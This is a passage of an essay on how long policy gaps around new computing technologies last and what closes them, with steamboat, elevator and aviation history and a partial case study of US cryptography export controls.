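# How long earlier gaps in computing policy lasted, what closed them, and what that suggests for frontier AI

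## What a policy vacuum is and how to measure one

A policy vacuum, or policy gap, is a period in which people already use a new computing ability while the rules for its use are missing or plainly inadequate. Computing has produced many. Government offices and companies kept computer files on citizens before any country had a data protection law. Civilian researchers developed their own strong encryption methods, which scramble a message so that only the intended reader can recover it, before American law had settled whether they could publish or export them. Software firms have sold programs for decades, mostly without any statute on who pays when a program fails. The latest candidate is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. How long such gaps last and what closes them depend heavily on what one counts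 as a gap and when the count begins.

### Moor's definition

The philosopher James Moor gave the term "policy vacuum" its meaning in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985). Computers give people new abilities, and with them new choices. Moor wrote that often either no policies exist for such a choice or "existing policies seem inadequate". A policy vacuum can therefore exist even where there are rules, if they work badly. Moor used "policy" for the conduct of both individuals and societies, but a history of law has to limit it to enforceable rules.

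Much wrongdoing that involves computers creates no policy vacuum. Moor gives the example of a burglar who steals office equipment, including computers. This is illegal and wrong for the same reasons as stealing a typewriter, so it requires no new policy.

A missing policy usually comes with a conceptual muddle. Moor's example is the protection of computer programs as intellectual property, where the right rule depends on what a program is. If it is the expression of an idea, like a novel, the traditional protection is copyright. If it is a process, like a method for making steel, the traditional protection is a patent. If it is more like an algorithm or a bare idea, perhaps nobody can own it. Lawmakers must also decide whether the version a machine reads is a copy of the version a programmer wrote. Their answers even settle some of the facts, because they determine when two programs count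 as the same program. So part of any gap is time people spend working out what the new thing is, and a faster legislature would not necessarily shorten that part.

Moor gave two reasons to expect computers to keep producing such gaps. The first is what he called logical malleability. A computer can carry out any activity that someone can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps, so new uses turn up in every field. The second is that a computer's operations are mostly invisible. In one of his examples, a bank's programmer had the computer take the fractions of a cent left over from rounding interest and deposit them in the programmer's own account. Theft law already covered this, but it was unclear which policy would best detect and prevent it. Invisibility also matters for measurement, because a harm that nobody can see may continue for years before anyone asks for a rule.

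### Old rules that fit badly

Lawyers have an old joke about people who see a gap everywhere. A Vermont justice of the peace supposedly could not decide a dispute over a butter churn because there was no law of churns. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, retells the story to make the point that existing law often disposes of a new technology without any controversy. When it does not, the trouble takes one of four forms:

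- **A need for special rules.** People can now do something that calls for a ban, a limit or a subsidy, and nobody has enacted one.
- **Uncertainty.** A rule exists, but lawyers cannot tell how it applies. American courts had to work out whether software was a good or a service, because different rules govern the sale of each.
- **Poor targeting.** The rule catches conduct it has no reason to catch, or misses conduct it should reach.
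- **Obsolescence.** The facts that justified the rule have changed. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to compensate copyright owners for copying onto digital tape. Copying then moved to the internet, where the act did little for them.

Only the need for special rules is a true absence of policy. In the other forms, existing rules fit badly, which can be just as troublesome. American courts, for instance, once accepted a business record without its author's testimony only if, among other conditions, it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computer systems constantly update their records and discard the originals, so the rule excluded ordinary computer records until many courts altered it.

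A rule can also reach too far. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a hacking statute from the 1980s that punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. A police officer with a valid login looked up a licence plate for private reasons, and prosecutors treated that as a crime under the act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, partly because the government's reading would have made criminals of millions of people who break workplace computer policies. The lower courts had split on the question for decades, and during that time nobody could say with confidence what the statute prohibited.

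Bad fit makes a gap harder to date, because the law has no clear starting date. It also explains why people looking at the same facts disagree about whether a gap exists. Dickinson holds that general law (contract, negligence, fraud and other law not written for a particular technology) already covers most of what new technologies do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes the more moderate position that a lack of targeted legislation does not amount to a lack of oversight. Liu (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, an article on robots that run on general AI models, where policy can lag seriously despite a good deal of existing law. Binding laws and safety standards for such machines already exist, Liu notes, but none of them requires regular public reporting of where the machines are at work or which tasks they take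 over from people.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can respond. Dickinson attributes much of the American delay to "ossification". Congress, presidents and the courts have required more and more analysis and review before an agency can issue a rule, and agency lawyers draft with the expected lawsuit in mind, so many agencies avoid making rules at all. By the time a rule is issued, the technology it describes may have changed. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* points out that regulators may also wait on purpose until a technology has matured enough for them to understand it, so a long gap does not prove that an institution is failing.

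David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By then businesses and habits have grown up around the technology. Collingridge recommended preferring technologies whose mistakes people can correct, and keeping several technical options open. Genus and Stirling find that later writers on responsible innovation have taken up his advice about correcting mistakes but made too little of his advice about keeping options open.

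*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to AI, noting that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but less severe in practice than its strongest version implies. Regulators began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, yet they largely caught up. One reason is that new machines often do harm in familiar ways. Engineers understood air pollution from combustion whatever engine produced it. The article's list of difficult cases includes diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities, a description that fits much of computing. It also counts catching up late as success only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible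 in the meantime.

### When to start the count

Regulatory lag is the time between a technology becoming usable and people making rules in response to it. *Regulatory lags for new technology*, a set of notes from 2013, distinguishes it from regulatory *delay*, the time an inventor spends waiting for permission that the law already requires. New medicines face delay because nobody may sell them without approval, while software mostly faces lag because anyone may release it and the rules come afterwards. The notes also point out that hardly anyone has compiled data on how long lags last, which is one reason loose claims about them are so common.

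One possible start of a policy vacuum is the first-use date, the year an ability left the laboratory or the state and came into real use. Armies and spy agencies, for example, had encryption long before civilians did. The other possible start is the trigger, meaning the court ruling, accident, scandal or attack that put the gap on the political agenda.

There is a decent argument for measuring a policy vacuum from some point after a technology's first use. *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation* (Kolacz and Quintavalla, 2018) looked at money, windmills and data storage over several centuries and found that rules followed widespread use and the disturbance it caused. Dutch landowners had drained their fields with windmills since the fifteenth century. One mill caused no trouble, but many together pumped so much water into the shared storage basin that neighbouring farmland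 was in danger of flooding. The regional water authorities responded with permits and, in Delfland in 1562, a fixed water level. Counting from the first mill would include years when there was no problem to regulate. The finding is weaker than it looks, though, because the paper deliberately excludes laws passed early out of fear, which are the cases that would contradict it.

Starting at the trigger has the opposite fault, because it leaves out the time when people were exposed to a harm that nobody in power had noticed. Liu's scheme helps because it separates the time institutions take to detect an effect reliably from the time they take to act once someone has verified it. The years from first use to trigger roughly measure detection, and the years from trigger to rule measure action. A country can be quick at either stage and slow at the other.

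High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, shows how much the measured lag depends on the starting point. *Regulatory lags for new technology* reports that it became possible in 1998 but stayed marginal until about 2005. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and rebounded within minutes. On June 10 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, published rules that pause trading in a share for five minutes after a 10 percent move. The lag was twelve years counting from 1998, about five years counting from 2005, and five weeks counting from the crash.

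### When to stop it

The end date is just as open to choice. One option is the first binding rule, meaning the first statute, regulation or settled precedent made for the ability in a given jurisdiction. A stricter option is broad coverage, the point at which enforceable rules reach most of the activity there. The 2010 trading rules applied only to shares in two large indexes and to some derivatives, and they dealt with sudden price swings rather than the speed of trading as such. The gap closed in 2010 if they count as the first binding rule, but under the stricter standard it could still be considered open in 2013.

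Liu proposes a useful minimum for deciding when a lag has ended. A new enforceable obligation ends it, but public statements and preliminary consultations do not. Liu also counts the opening of a formal regulatory review, which is more generous than requiring a first binding rule, because a review binds no one. Whichever end date is used, it does not show whether the rules work. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* distinguishes counting laws from measuring what they achieve, and even broad coverage by enforceable rules does not show that anyone is safer.

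Finally, measuring a gap requires choosing a jurisdiction. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. Britain regulated aviation in 1920, a gap of 17 years, and the United States passed a federal act in 1926, a gap of 23. Within the United States, a state may act long before Congress does, and Congress can override state rules with federal law, which is called preemption.

An invented example shows how these choices combine. Suppose that in 1990 a firm begins to sell door locks that landlords can control from an office computer. In 1998 a fault locks several hundred tenants out on a winter night, and newspapers cover it for weeks. In 2000 parliament passes a law regulating the locks, but only in buildings with more than a hundred flats. In 2015 it extends the law to all rented homes.

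| Start | End | Length of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger (1998) | First binding rule (2000) | 2 years |
| First use (1990) | First binding rule (2000) | 10 years |
| Trigger (1998) | Broad coverage (2015) | 17 years |
| First use (1990) | Broad coverage (2015) | 25 years |

A minister could truthfully say that the government acted within 2 years, and a tenants' union that it took 25. Neither number is useful for comparison unless the reader knows how the other cases were counted.

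If landlords in a neighbouring country also bought the locks in 1990 and its parliament has passed nothing by 2026, that gap is an open case, and we know only its minimum length, 36 years. Leaving open cases out because they have no end date makes gaps look shorter than they are. If two other countries closed their gaps after 10 and 14 years, the average of the closed cases is 12 years. With the open case included, the average is at least 20.

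### What triggers a rule and what fills the gap

A trigger explains why people acted when they did, but not what they made. A statute, an agency's regulation, a court precedent, a technical standard or a contract can fill a gap, and these differ in whom they bind. A statute can bind everyone in the country, while a contract binds the people who signed it. A standard or voluntary code is often soft law, which sets expectations that no court directly enforces. Soft law does not count as a first binding rule, however much it changes behaviour.

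A policy gap can close without a trigger such as a scandal or a crash. Courts changed the rule on business records through ordinary lawsuits, with no scandal. Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011 at Google's urging, before any notorious crash. A court ruling can fill a gap by settling the question, or act as a trigger by alarming legislators into settling it themselves.

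A crisis that comes shortly before a rule can easily get too much credit for it. New rules followed the flash crash by five weeks, but the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked for public comment on high-frequency trading that January, almost four months before the crash, and had already heard warnings about it from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The crash surely sped up the commission's work, but the dates alone don't show how much longer the rules would have taken without it.

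## Four views of what closes a gap

How much a crash or a scandal speeds up a rule depends on what makes people write rules in the first place. There are four common answers:

- Crises force legislatures to act.
- Courts applying general law do most of the work, and special statutes often do harm.
- Private standards, contracts and soft law fill the gap sooner than the state can.
- Gaps close when an organised interest, or the state itself, wants a rule.

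The people who hold these views argue mostly from older technologies such as steamboats, elevators and aircraft.

### Crises force legislatures to act

Steamboats are the standard example. Robert Fulton's *Clermont* began running on the Hudson in 1807, and for the next 31 years no federal safety law applied to steamboats. On April 25, 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded just after it left a landing near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. That July, Congress passed the first federal safety regulation of any kind. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the disaster "forced Congress to take steps".

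The historian John Burke gave a fuller version in 1966. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), an economics paper that set out to test Burke's account, summarises it. According to Burke, Americans had assumed that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. But boiler explosions killed some 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848, and public outcry and pressure from scientists and engineers slowly weakened that assumption.

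It took this much because the obstacles were large. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, lists opposition from owners, disagreement about why boilers exploded, and doubts about whether the Constitution let Congress interfere with private property. A disaster makes doing nothing much harder to defend, even though it resolves none of these objections. The steamboat historian Louis Hunter, quoted by Langlois and colleagues, thought that calculations of risk moved legislators less than "the shock of individual disasters".

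The whole series of disasters fits this view less well than the *Moselle* does on its own.

| Disaster | Deaths | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| *Aetna*, 1824 | 13 | A bill died soon after leaving committee |
| *Helen McGregor*, 1830 | about 60 | Officials paid for research on boilers; a safety bill of 1832 failed |
| *Moselle*, April 1838 | about 150 | First steamboat act, ten weeks later |
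| *Henry Clay*, July 1852 | at least 70 | Second act, 33 days later |
| *Sultana*, April 1865 | over 1,700 | Third act, almost six years later |

The number of deaths explains very little here, since the deadliest wreck had the slowest response. Earlier action in Congress seems to matter more. The Senate had already passed a bill early in 1838, at President Van Buren's urging, when the *Moselle* disaster prompted the House to act. By 1852 people had been complaining about the first act for more than a decade, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the second act. That act came 33 days after the *Henry Clay* disaster, but the campaign for it had begun long before.

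*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey 2026), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, tells the same history. Its argument is about the quality of early laws, although it looks like a case for the crisis view. Lindsey sets out to explain what was wrong with S.B. 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that the governor vetoed in 2024, and argues that first attempts to regulate a new technology tend to share the same design flaws: lawmakers lack technical expertise, nobody oversees enforcement centrally, and the rules cannot adapt.

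The 1838 act required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe but did not define "safe". Local judges appointed the inspectors, and the law barred anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats, which ruled out many of the people who understood them. The 1852 act specified boiler materials and pressure tests and required pilots and engineers to hold licences, but it still left enforcement to local officials. The *Sultana* sailed under that act, grossly overloaded and with a badly patched boiler. The 1871 act was the first to set up a central authority, and by Lindsey's account steamboat safety never needed another reform on that scale. So the steamboat gap lasted 31 years if it ended with the first binding rule, and 64 if it ended with a system that worked.

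Langlois and colleagues ran regressions on western river traffic and found no measurable effect from the first act, in 1838, but a sharp drop in explosions after the second, in 1852. They also found that boats were getting safer throughout the period. Averaging their yearly figures gives about 19 explosions per billion person-miles in 1831–37, 9 in 1845–51 and 2 in 1853–60. Builders had switched to better iron, and a new pump kept water in the boilers while a boat stood at the dock, where most explosions happened. The economists suggest that federal research on boilers may have improved safety more than federal rules did.

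If the crisis view is right, first binding rules should follow soon after a trigger and seldom come without one. Abilities that do steady, undramatic harm should stay unregulated for a long time. Statutes passed in quiet years would count against this view, and so would large disasters that were not followed by binding rules, like those of 1824 and 1830.

### General law does most of the work

Frank Easterbrook, an American appeals judge, gave the best-known statement of this view at a conference on internet law. *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) argued that there was no more reason for a law of cyberspace than for a law of the horse. Many cases involve horses, including disputes over sales, racing, kicks and veterinary care. A course that collected these cases would teach very little, because the ordinary rules of contract, property and negligence decide them. Easterbrook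 concluded that the right approach to computer networks was to get intellectual property law right in general and then apply it to them.

Easterbrook distrusted special rules for two reasons. He thought lawyers' beliefs about computers were likely to be false, and that whatever they did know would soon go out of date. He also thought mistakes in legislation were common, "never more so than when the technology is galloping forward". He therefore advised, "If you don't know what is best, let people make their own arrangements." But he also asked for clearer rules, property rights in things like internet domain names, and institutions that would help people bargain. He suggested, for example, that every file could carry its own terms for copying and payment, which computers would read and carry out automatically.

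One of the lecture's own examples fits poorly with the idea that courts close gaps. Researchers had been photocopying journal articles for decades, and whether they could legally do so depended on "fair use", the part of copyright law that allows some copying without permission. One federal court ruled on the question in 1973, and the Supreme Court split four to four on that ruling in 1975. In 1995 a divided appeals court ruled the opposite way in a case about a company's researchers. Easterbrook concluded that if the law could not cope with photocopiers, it had no hope of designing special rules for computers. But in the photocopying cases, judges also applied a general rule for more than twenty years and left people unsure what they were allowed to copy.

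Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that studying cyberspace does teach something general about regulation. His main point was that software constrains people, much as law does. For example, a program can block a user from copying a file before any court is involved.

Dickinson holds that general law already covers most of what new technologies do, and gives the longest history in support of that view. Elisha Otis demonstrated a safety brake for elevators in New York in 1854. A department store there installed the first passenger elevator in 1857, then removed it because customers would not ride. As elevators spread, people hurt in or around them asked courts to treat them as specially dangerous. Judges mostly declined and applied the ordinary duty to take reasonable care.

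Legislatures then passed detailed statutes anyway. In many states nobody under eighteen could operate an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet a minute (a little over two miles an hour). Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson treats these laws as typical of legislation driven by fear of something new.

The British Locomotive Act of 1865, which Lindsey describes, is probably the most famous case. It required a person with a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle and limited speeds to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament wrote it for heavy steam engines, but it also applied to the light motor cars that appeared two decades later, and it stayed in force until 1896. Critics have long said that it made Britain lose its lead in car making, though Lindsey does not try to prove this.

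Dickinson's deeper argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. To write the best rule for everyone, a legislature needs to know what each person would choose in their own circumstances. That knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and some of it does not exist until they have to decide. Dickinson gives the example of buying a house and not knowing how much fire insurance to get until it was time to choose. Courts do not need this knowledge, because they only have to decide the dispute in front of them.

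The weakness of the elevator history is that Dickinson doesn't examine whether the statutes reduced accidents. The history also shows that a court can settle a question and still leave an injured person with nothing. In 1895 the Wisconsin Supreme Court threw out a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the injured person had no contract with the company. Courts also can act only when somebody sues. The 1838 steamboat act made an explosion evidence of negligence in itself, which should have made lawsuits easy to win, yet Langlois and colleagues report that few people sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

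Rinehart's *The Value of Waiting* (2025) adds an argument from finance. A "real option" is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. That right has value because the future is uncertain, and a firm that invests today gives it up. Regulators face a similar choice between acting now and waiting until they know more.

A made-up example shows when this works. Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. A rule would bring a benefit of 100 if it is dangerous and a loss of 60 if it is harmless, and legislatures rarely repeal such rules. Acting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20. Suppose instead that the regulator waits a year, learns the truth, and acts only if the technology is dangerous, by which time harm worth 20 has already happened. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × (100 − 20) = 40, so it is the better choice. If the year of waiting does harm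 worth 80, it is worth only 10, and the regulator should act at once. In general, waiting wins when

(1 − p) × C > p × L

where p is the probability that the technology is dangerous, C is the cost of an unnecessary rule and L is the harm that waiting allows if the danger is real.

The formula also assumes that waiting will reveal the answer, that the rule is hard to undo (if repeal were easy, C would be small), and that the rule will be as easy to impose later as it is now. Collingridge denied the last assumption. To people who think AI regulation cannot wait, Rinehart replies that the government already has strong tools, including more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, and that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks.

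If the general-law view is right, courts should resolve most new questions by extending familiar doctrines, and special statutes should age badly. Decades of contradictory court rulings, or harms over which nobody can realistically sue, would count against it. Special statutes that clearly worked, as the 1852 act did, also count against it.

### Private rules arrive first

Gary Marchant, an American law professor, writes in *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem* (2020), which Dickinson quotes, that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate any emerging technology comprehensively, even if they wanted to. Marchant's work on soft law offers an alternative. A professional body, a group of firms or an agency can write a code of practice without waiting for a legislature, revise it when the technology changes, and use it in several countries at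 once, but compliance is voluntary.

Gervais (2010) argues in *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* that regulators should hold back from technologies that are still far from fully developed. Such technologies change unpredictably, so a rule is unlikely to work as intended, and some tend to be self-regulating. Gervais mentions that when biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms in the 1970s, they chose to regulate themselves to prevent government regulation, and that the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to regulate or ban the research.

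The American comic book industry is a less admirable example. In 1954 a psychiatrist's bestselling attack on comics and a Senate hearing on juvenile delinquency alarmed the publishers. By October they had a code that banned nudity and explicit violence and required respect for authority, and Dickinson notes that it shaped the industry for decades. No statute required the code. The publishers acted within months because they feared a federal law, just as the biologists had adopted their rules early to prevent one.

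*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system that depends on the state in this way. A statute would let the government authorise and oversee several private bodies. An AI developer could choose to join one, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer could not be sued for harm that customers caused by misusing its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, with safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient.

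Ball gives several reasons for not handing the job to one government regulator. Agencies adopt new technology slowly, and Congress underfunds them even when both parties support their work, as with the bureau that enforces American export controls on AI chips. Rival AI companies need to share safety information without breaking antitrust law, and they may not trust an agency that could use the information against them. With a single regulator, teachers, doctors, lawyers and every other profession that AI threatens would also have one place to lobby for restrictions.

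Part of Ball's argument is against relying on general law alone. If criminals used an AI system to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police could pursue every one under existing law, but the system's developer might still have little reason to prevent the next 10,000. But Ball's scheme needs both a statute and a court system. Protection from lawsuits is worth having only if lawsuits are a real threat, so developers would have little reason to join in a field where injured people rarely win.

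If the private-rules view is right, codes, standards and contracts should be in place years before the first binding rule, and most firms should follow them. Evidence against it would include private rules that appear only under threat of a statute and lapse when the threat recedes, and contracts that just shift losses onto the parties least able to refuse.

### Somebody wants a rule

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry generally acquires the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The economist Mancur Olson had already explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the public does not stop this. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households a dollar a year and brings ten firms ten million dollars each. No household will spend an afternoon fighting over a dollar, but each firm will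 hire a lobbyist. By the same reasoning, a gap will stay open when the people it harms are many and scattered, however large the total harm.

Aviation is the most benign example. Leaders of the American industry urged the federal government to regulate them because they believed flying could not become a large business without federal safety standards. This led to the Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the government licensed pilots and certified aircraft. An industry still waiting for customers can sincerely want regulation, and in this case passengers benefited too.

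The Meat Inspection Act of 1906 is usually cited as evidence for the crisis view, because it followed public outrage over the filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants that Upton Sinclair described in his novel *The Jungle*. But Lindsey adds that the largest packers, who at first opposed federal inspection, changed their position once they saw it as a way to win back customers. They supported the act on condition that taxpayers paid for the inspectors. Some historians argue that it also hurt smaller competitors, for whom compliance was harder. The scandal gave the packers a reason to want a rule, and they then helped shape it.

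Similarly, Langlois and colleagues report that western steamboat owners wanted the government to pay for inspections and pushed for it to license engineers, perhaps to shift some of the cost of training them. The 1852 act gave them both and, at their urging, dropped the provision that made an explosion evidence of negligence. In Britain, carriage operators and railway companies had lobbied for the Locomotive Act of 1865, which held back a competitor.

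Sometimes the organised interest is the state. Printing presses let critics of the English Crown spread their arguments faster than officials could find the printers. Dickinson describes how the government responded by limiting the number of printers, requiring them to obtain licences and having censors read books before publication. Because the government itself felt threatened, it made these rules without an accident or a request from industry.

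But Ball observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules that would keep competitors out. Rinehart suggests that companies support rules for a different reason, to gain certainty. Meta, the owner of Facebook, supports a federal law on children's apps, and Rinehart thinks the most likely reason is that one federal law is easier to deal with than many state laws and lawsuits.

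If the organised-interest view is right, somebody with money or power should be asking for a rule before it appears, and its details should suit them. Almost every law benefits someone, so finding a beneficiary afterwards is weak evidence, and a fair test has to look for a request that came before the rule. A binding rule that passed with support only from scattered members of the public, despite opposition from every organised interest in the field, would count heavily against the view.

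### Where the views part

The four views are easier to combine than their supporters suggest, because they often explain different things. With meat, for example, a scandal explains when the act passed, and the packers' demands explain much of what it contained. The views still conflict on four points.

The four views differ on whether courts settle disputes. Easterbrook and Dickinson expect judges to work out an answer that lasts. People who think crises or interests drive the law see a judgment more often as a trigger or a bargaining chip, and expect a legislature or an agency to settle the matter. The American dispute over cryptography exports is a good test because people fought it in the courts and in Washington at the same time.

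The views differ on whether a law needs a crisis. Steamboat laws are a poor test, because boilers exploded so often that any law would have followed an explosion. Data protection is a better one, because computer files on citizens do harm without a conspicuous disaster.

People who distrust regulation disagree about whether private rules can replace law. Easterbrook would let people make their own contracts, provided that courts enforce them. Ball thinks that private bodies need the backing of a statute, and the threat of lawsuits to get developers to join. Software liability is the longest test of the question, since contracts have mostly governed it for decades.

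The last disagreement is over how much a single event speeds up regulation. The steamboat acts came between 33 days and almost six years after the disasters usually credited for them. A better measure than this delay would compare each rule with the drafts, hearings and lobbying already under way the day before the disaster.

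## Did the courts end the export controls on cryptography? The United States, 1976 to 2000

Cryptography is the science of protecting information with mathematics, and encryption is its best-known use. Until the 1970s, soldiers, diplomats and spies were almost the only Americans who used strong encryption. Civilians then learned to make it, and for more than twenty years the government tried to limit its spread with export rules meant for weapons. The government dropped most of the limits in January 2000.

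The Commerce Department issued the rule that freed most encryption exports, though a popular explanation is that the courts made the government end the controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student in California, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and judges agreed that computer code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. According to the Free Speech Center's encyclopedia entry *Bernstein v. United States Department of States*, he won and the case is still the leading one on encryption and free speech. But an appeals court withdrew the main ruling in his favour within five months.

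### Weapons rules for civilian software

After the Second World War, almost everyone who bought cryptographic equipment worked for an army or a government. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that the United States therefore put all cryptography on its munitions list, whatever the product's purpose. Both opposed the controls, and Whitfield Diffie had helped invent the civilian technology, so they write as participants.

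An exporter of munitions needed a State Department licence for each product and each customer. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2001 report for Congress, *Encryption Export Controls*, the law did not require officials to consider whether foreign firms already sold the same thing, and no court could review a decision to put an item on the munitions list. Goods with both civilian and military uses, such as aircraft and copying machines, came under the Commerce Department's lighter rules.

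The munitions rules made sense for cipher machines sold to foreign armies, but they suited commercial software badly. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a company would spend choosing a whole computer system. Manufacturers also had to name the final customer, and those that sold through resellers often didn't know who that was.

At the same time, Americans could import encryption of any strength and use or sell it within the United States. Weapons exports were strictly regulated and domestic use of encryption was not regulated at all, but there was no policy on whether a scientist could publish a new method or how strong a commercial product could be if foreigners might buy it. The gap was mostly one of bad fit, but it also involved the conceptual muddle that Moor described, because nobody had settled whether an encryption program was a text or a machine. In the 1990s the State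 Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book that contained encryption programs, but not a disk of the same programs.

### Why a 40-bit key was weak

A key is a string of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. An attacker who knows the encryption method but not the key can try every possible key until the message becomes readable. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work:

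- A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values.
- A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, or about 72 quadrillion.
- A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Both sides in the export dispute measured the strength of encryption by key length, which is a valid measure only if the method has no flaw that lets an attacker skip most of the work.

Diffie and Landau estimate that in 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month but would have needed more than 5,000 years for a 56-bit key. Computers then got faster, and attackers learned to share the work among many machines. In January 1997 someone broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2001 report *Encryption Technology*. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that it could break a 56-bit key for less than $250,000. Nobody had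 publicly broken a 128-bit key.

A 40-bit limit on exports therefore meant that a competitor or thief with modest equipment could read what the exported product was supposed to protect. The limit also weakened the products sold to Americans, who could legally buy encryption of any strength. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Two versions of a product cost more than one and had to work together, and foreign customers could see that theirs was the worse one, so most companies sold the weak version everywhere.

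Forty-bit encryption was also a problem for the government's eavesdroppers. Their equipment had a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and it could not do so when the messages were encrypted. Even weak encryption would therefore have overwhelmed them if enough people had used it.

### Scientists get an informal rule, 1976 to 1984

In 1976 Diffie and Martin Hellman, both at Stanford University, published the paper *New Directions in Cryptography*. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key by some safe route, such as a courier. Diffie and Hellman showed how strangers could agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper heard everything they sent.

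Here is how it works with small numbers. Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. Alice secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15, divides 5¹⁵ by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 19. Alice divides 19⁶ by 23, Bob divides 8¹⁵ by 23, and both get the remainder 2, their shared key. The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19 but neither secret number. With numbers hundreds of digits long, working back to the secrets would have taken impossibly long by any method known at the time. The method is the basis of safe shopping on the internet, where buyer and seller have usually never met.

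In 1977 the government also adopted the Data Encryption Standard, a 56-bit method based on IBM's work, for its own unclassified data. Banks and other businesses soon adopted it too. IBM's original design had a 128-bit key, and critics suspected that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had wanted a shorter one that it could break. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress requested, reports that some of the NSA's other changes seem to have made the method stronger.

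The NSA had no policy for dealing with professors. In 1977 one of its employees, acting unofficially, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a conference talk by Hellman's group might violate the export laws. The researchers consulted Stanford's lawyers and gave the talk. The agency also had a secrecy order placed on a patent application filed by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and later lifted it.

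The warning had a basis in the rules, because the munitions list covered "technical data" as well as equipment, and telling a foreigner about such data could count as exporting it. But in May 1978 lawyers at the Justice Department told President Carter's science adviser that the rules were presumptively unconstitutional. They restated their reasons in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981). A rule that requires official permission before people speak is a "prior restraint", which American courts almost never allow. The lawyers thought the State Department could save its licensing system for cryptographic information if it defined precisely when it would refuse a licence and went promptly to court to defend each refusal.

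In 1981, Justice Department lawyers warned that even a narrower draft of the export rules could apply to a university lecturer, or to an engineer discussing theory at home with foreign friends. The department's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) still found serious constitutional problems in the next draft. The government's own lawyers had therefore made the central argument of Bernstein's lawsuit more than a decade before he filed it. When an exporter later cited these opinions, the U.S. Department of State replied that they concerned technical data, whereas a disk of working software was a product.

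Meanwhile, scientists had settled their part of the dispute without a statute. The NSA asked the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to study the problem. Diffie and Landau write that the agency hoped for legal limits on research. The council's committee instead proposed that authors could voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The arrangement began in 1980, so soft law filled this gap within four years of Diffie and Hellman's paper. By 1996 the agency had asked for only a few changes, and the National Research Council saw no lasting harm to research. But the arrangement covered only papers, not products, and gave no legal protection to a researcher who wanted to publish a working program.

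### The state asks for a rule and does not get it, 1992 to 1996

When the Cold War ended, the software industry pressed harder for permission to export cryptography. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software, agreed that products using either of two RSA methods with keys of up to 40 bits would get quick export approval. Stronger products could generally go only to banks and to foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

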